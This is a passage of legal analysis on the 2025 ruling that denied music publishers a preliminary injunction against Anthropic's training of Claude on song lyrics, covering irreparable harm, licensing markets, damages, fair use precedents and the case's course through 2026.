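This gap in the evidence mattered because a reputation depends on what other people think, and Anthropic had described training as a process "invisible to the public". If Anthropic trains Claude on a song and Claude never repeats any of it, listeners have no obvious reason to think less of its writer. The publishers needed more specific evidence, such as a songwriter whose fans had turned against her because they wrongly believed she had agreed to the training.

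### Loss of control

The publishers' argument about control depended less on outputs. Copyright gives an owner the right to refuse permission, and Anthropic allegedly took that choice away as soon as it copied the lyrics, whatever Claude later did with them. Lee acknowledged that artists value control over their work but pointed out that all copyright infringement involves some loss of control.

If losing control over a work were enough to show irreparable harm, any copyright owner who would probably win the case would automatically have shown it, and it would stop being a separate requirement. For example, someone who copies a photograph onto a website without asking also takes away the photographer's control, but a licence fee might fully make up for that loss.

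Courts used to presume irreparable harm once a copyright owner had shown that it would probably win. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that winning an infringement case does not automatically entitle the owner to an injunction. The Ninth Circuit concluded in *Perfect 10 v. Google* (2011) that, after *eBay*, the presumption no longer applied in copyright cases. Anthropic cited both decisions in Tennessee, where the publishers had suggested that they could still benefit from the presumption. It argued that their claim about control would in effect restore the presumption.

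Lee agreed in substance. She wrote that accepting the publishers' argument "on this record" would imply an automatic right to an injunction in every copyright case, a right the Ninth Circuit had rejected. The words "on this record" leave room for a future plaintiff to win on loss of control, but only with evidence of harm that the loss had caused or was likely to cause.

The publishers and their supporters made claims that could have supported a better argument. According to Radio X, the publishers warned in 2023 that Anthropic would use the lyrics "to train a more-powerful Claude" and that the "damage will be done" by the end of the case. Supporting groups, including RIAA and Songwriters of North America, said that delay would let infringing models become "ever more entrenched" and that the full damage was "incalculable".

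The strongest version of this argument concerns a songwriter who would refuse to license her lyrics for AI training at any price. If Anthropic trains and releases a model on them while the case is pending, a later victory may bring her money but may not restore her choice to refuse. Removing one song's influence from a trained model is much harder than ceasing to sell infringing copies, and Lee herself worried about the cost of retraining. The argument also answers the objection about automatic injunctions, because most copyright cases do not involve this difficulty.

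It is a good argument, but the publishers and their allies were in a weak position to make it. The RIAA devoted much of its brief to showing that Anthropic could afford licences and that lyric services already license millions of songs. That suggests the industry mainly wanted to be paid. To show otherwise, the publishers needed testimony from songwriters who would turn down any offer and had the contractual right to do so.

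The timing was also a problem. Anthropic said that the publishers and their agents had obtained lyrics from Claude as early as June 2023 but did not complain until they sued in October. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Anthropic argued at the 2024 hearing that models it had not yet trained posed no imminent injury. If Anthropic had already trained Claude on the publishers' lyrics, as they alleged, a songwriter who objected on principle had lost the chance to refuse before the case began. An injunction could only have stopped Anthropic from training on her lyrics again.

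## The ruling on licensing losses, damages and fair use

The publishers also argued that Anthropic's training made their lyrics less valuable to license in two markets: the existing one with lyric sites and the aggregators that supply them, and the new one for AI training. Lee found too little evidence of harm in either. She added that money could make up for any loss of training licences, and that the publishers might have no right to charge for training.

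### The existing lyric market

The publishers license lyrics to aggregators such as LyricFind and Musixmatch, to websites such as Genius, and to music services such as Spotify, according to the 2026 motion by Concord Music Group and the other plaintiffs. The aggregators then sublicense them to Google and others. Lee wrote that the publishers had identified no deal that they lost or had to renegotiate on worse terms, Barry Sookman reports. She also saw no evidence that training Claude reduced fees from these licensees, which she said offer "entirely different services and do not compete with Claude".

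That last remark is debatable. The publishers argued in 2026 that people ask Claude for the same things they get from licensed lyric sources, such as a song's words, the title of a half-remembered song, or a translation. A chatbot that recites lyrics does compete to some extent with a lyric site such as Genius. But that competition comes from Claude's outputs, which the stipulation had already taken out of the motion, and training alone doesn't give people a reason to stop using lyric sites.

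### The training licence market

The argument about training licences was more promising, because Anthropic had allegedly taken for free what the publishers wanted to sell. The publishers told Lee that if Anthropic kept using the lyrics, even while the case was pending, its conduct would "become entrenched in the AI industry and the public consciousness". This would "permanently undermine" their leverage with other AI developers, who would have less reason to pay for something that a rival got for free.

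Lee did not reject this logic, but she found that the publishers' declarations gave no "details or specifics" about how, if at all, Anthropic's training had affected their negotiations with other developers. The declarations also did not explain how the training would harm the market in future. An email from a developer citing Anthropic as a reason to pay less would have helped, as would an economist's estimate of the effect on prices.

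Such evidence may have been hard to find at the time. In a March 2026 brief, RIAA and seven other music groups listed the industry's AI licensing deals, and the earliest one they dated was from August 2025, five months after Lee's ruling. But the same brief quotes the National Music Publishers' Association telling the Copyright Office that music companies were "currently licensing works for use in training AI models". It is unclear why nobody could describe one of those negotiations to Lee.

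### Why Lee thought money would be enough

Lee then held that even if the publishers had shown harm to the market, they had not shown that damages would fail to repair it, according to Farella Braun + Martel. Her reasoning, as Music Business Worldwide reported it, went roughly as follows:

1. Other AI developers were buying licences to train on copyrighted material.
2. The publishers' own evidence showed that this market "has grown over the course of this lawsuit rather than diminished".
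3. Because people buy and sell these licences, a court can work out what one should have cost.
4. If the publishers win, Anthropic can pay that amount in damages, so the loss is not irreparable.

In a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers 'remain very confident' of winning Anthropic case*, the publishers said Lee had denied the motion on the "narrow grounds" that money could compensate them, and that they would pursue damages "vigorously". The statement leaves out her criticism of the injunction's scope and her findings that they lacked evidence. It also refers to "our damages for this injury", although Lee had not found an injury.

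An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was pleased that the court had not granted the publishers' "disruptive and amorphous request", according to Claims Journal (2025). "Amorphous" fairly summarizes Lee's view of the request's scope. As for "disruptive", she mentioned the hardship to Anthropic as a concern but never weighed it against the hardship to the publishers.

### What a growing market shows

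Lee treated growth in the market for AI training licences as a sign that Anthropic was not harming it. A market can grow and still be smaller than it would have been without unlicensed training, and licences might have sold for more if every developer had needed one. But the publishers had to prove this, and they gave Lee no estimate of what the market would have looked like otherwise.

The second was as a sign that training licences have a price. At the time, this inference was somewhat weak for lyrics. Music Business Worldwide thought Lee had in mind deals such as OpenAI's with News Corp, the Financial Times and Shutterstock. None of these is a music company, and such deals may cover more than permission to train. The Atlantic, for example, announced its 2024 agreement with OpenAI as a "product and content partnership". Some buyers may also have paid to avoid a lawsuit. A court would have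 to separate the amount paid for training from the amount paid for other rights and services.

Later deals have strengthened Lee's inference. According to the RIAA, Musixmatch signed AI licensing deals for lyrics with Universal Music Publishing Group and two other major publishers in October 2025. The plaintiffs say they have licensed songs for training to Udio and Klay Vision, two AI music companies. A court could start from those contracts, but it would have to adjust for Claude being a general chatbot and for lyrics being a tiny part of its training text.

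Estimates of the whole market are less useful. RIAA wrote that it could exceed $30 billion by 2034, but the two sources it cites give "close to $30 billion within a decade" and $23.18 billion. A brief from book, news and academic publishing groups (AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild, 2026) cites a forecast of $18.47 billion for 2034. At least two of these forecasts are for AI training datasets in general, which can include material unrelated to copyright licences.

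### Whether a court could measure lost bargaining power

Suppose another AI developer would have paid a publisher $10 million to train on its catalogue, but offers $6 million because Anthropic pays nothing. If the publisher wins its lawsuit against Anthropic, the court can estimate what Anthropic should have paid for its own licence. The $4 million difference is a separate loss, because the other developer kept that money. To recover it from Anthropic, the publisher would have to prove that Anthropic's conduct caused the low offer. Anthropic could blame the uncertainty over fair use, or the many other developers that train on text without paying.

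Lee's four steps address the first loss but mostly not the second. Courts often treat harm as irreparable because it is too hard to measure, so the publishers had a decent argument about the second loss. But they first had to show that developers were likely to offer them less, and they had not. The loss might also be temporary. If the publishers won, every developer would learn that it needed a licence, and the publishers would regain their bargaining power, except in any long-term deals they had already signed at low prices.

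Copyright law also lets an owner who registered a work in time avoid the measurement problem by claiming statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which is the amount the publishers are seeking. For the 499 songs now in the suit, the total would be at least about $374,000 and, if the infringement was wilful, at most about $75 million. A court can therefore always arrive at a figure, but with a range this wide, that figure may have little to do with lost bargaining power. Lee is not reported to have relied on statutory damages.

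### The unsettled right to charge for training

Lee also objected to the claim about training licences because publishers can lose licence fees only if they are entitled to charge them. If training on lyrics is fair use, Anthropic and its competitors need no permission, and the publishers have lost nothing that the law protects. Lee wrote that the publishers were asking her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had settled the fair use question. She refused to grant an injunction based on licensing rights "that have not yet been established".

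The publishers urged courts to treat copyrighted works in emerging technology markets "with caution and care". Lee thought this weighed against the publishers, since new technologies often test the limits of copyright.

Together, her two points leave the publishers little basis for an injunction over lost licensing fees. If training is fair use, they have no fees to recover, and if it is not, Anthropic can pay them later.

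Lee's reasoning on fair use is rather broad, however. A preliminary injunction always comes before a final decision on the plaintiff's rights, and judges normally deal with this by asking whether the plaintiff will probably win. Lee could have asked whether Anthropic's fair use defence would probably fail, but she instead counted the uncertainty against the publishers when considering harm. If other judges apply this reasoning broadly, copyright owners will struggle to get a preliminary injunction whenever the law is unsettled, which is often when a new technology is spreading fastest. The reasoning probably made no difference in this case, because the lack of evidence was enough to defeat the motion.

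The judge did not decide whether the training was fair use. She called fair use "an open question", and the publishers said she had "explicitly declined" to decide it. She also left the other requirements for an injunction undecided, as TorrentFreak noted. Some summaries wrongly reported a fair use ruling. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic wins court ruling blocking record labels' injunction* (2025) said that she "applied fair use doctrine" and that she reasoned nobody would replace streaming music with lyrics written by Claude.

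### How *Bartz* and *Kadrey* treated lost licence fees

Three months later, two other judges in the Northern District of California ruled on whether training on books was fair use. Their rulings do not bind Lee, but both judges had to decide whether lost licensing fees for training count as harm to the market for a work, one of the four fair use factors.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. He assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle the authors to it.

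Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same result on licence fees two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case about Meta's Llama models. He reasoned that counting lost fees as harm would be circular. Anyone who uses a work without paying deprives its owner of a fee, so this factor would favour the owner in every case. He therefore held that lost fees for a transformative use (one with a new purpose or character) do not count as harm. He ruled for Meta because the authors had little evidence of other harm, but he thought that in many cases AI companies would lose and have to pay for licences. That expectation fits Lee's view that the usual remedy is money.

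In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. This was not the price of a training licence. Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, and the settlement gave it no licence for future training. The claims still heading for trial concerned millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries and kept. At $3,000 each, the publishers' 499 songs would bring them about $1.5 million, a fiftieth of the maximum they could claim. The settlement shows that a very large copyright claim against an AI company can end in a payment. But the threat of statutory damages probably explains most of the figure, so it is not evidence that anyone measured the authors' lost fees or bargaining power.

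### The 2026 arguments on licensing

Lee now has to decide the question she left open in 2025. In its April 2026 motion for summary judgment, Anthropic argued that the publishers cannot claim a market for training licences, PayAuthors reports. MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the training as "transformative". If Lee agrees that it is and follows *Kadrey*, the lost licensing fees will not count as market harm.

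The publishers say that the market for training licences is "already thriving and well established", with hundreds of agreements, and also that Anthropic "is destroying that market as it is still developing". These claims are hard to reconcile, and Lee used roughly the first one against them in 2025. But the test is different this time. To get an injunction, the publishers had to show that Anthropic was likely to cause them irreparable harm. To defeat fair use, they argue, they need only show that the potential market would suffer if conduct like Anthropic's became widespread, and Anthropic has the burden of proving its defence. Evidence that was too weak for an injunction may therefore be enough now.

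Anthropic's position is awkward in a similar way. It won in 2025 partly because developers were buying training licences. But RIAA points out that in October 2023 Anthropic had told the Copyright Office that always requiring licences would "effectively lock up access to the vast majority of works". The two positions are compatible, because licensing can be practical for some works and impractical for most, but the growth of licensing makes the 2023 warning less persuasive.

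RIAA responds to the circularity problem by arguing that the market is real, so counting its losses does not require assuming a hypothetical one. It relies on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which a federal appeals court in New York counted lost licence fees when a company photocopied scientific articles. The book and news groups made the related argument that unlicensed training interferes with the deals copyright owners are signing with technology companies, according to Publishers Weekly (2026). These arguments will help only if Lee finds that the training was not transformative. The *Texaco* court did not consider the photocopying transformative, but Alsup and Chhabria both thought that AI training was.

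The publishers can distinguish their case from the two 2025 rulings because the plaintiffs in those cases had no evidence that the models gave out their books. They argue that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics partly so that it could supply lyrics, which is the same purpose their licensees serve. Whether the publishers can charge for training may therefore depend on Claude's outputs, which Lee set aside when she considered the training ban.

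### The case since the ruling

Loeb & Loeb reports that Lee had dismissed the two claims about users' infringement the day after she refused the injunction, partly because the publishers alleged only that unnamed users "might" ask Claude for lyrics. She revived the claims in October 2025, but the publishers permanently dropped them on 20 April 2026 in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026). Anthropic had declined to agree to the dismissal and instead asked Lee to rule in its favour on both claims. The claims of direct infringement and removal of song credits remain.

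Lee heard arguments on summary judgment on 21 and 30 October 2026. Law360 reported that she appeared open to the defence that training on lyrics is fair use at the first hearing, but called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at the second. No ruling had become public by early December.

The second lawsuit arose from *Bartz*. The publishers said they had learned from Alsup's rulings that Anthropic used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, and in August 2025 they asked to add claims about this to the first case. Lee refused in October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026), and the publishers brought the second suit three months later. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes it as a $3 billion case about sheet music and songbooks, which matches the maximum statutory damages for the 20,000-odd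 songs involved. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that in November 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint.
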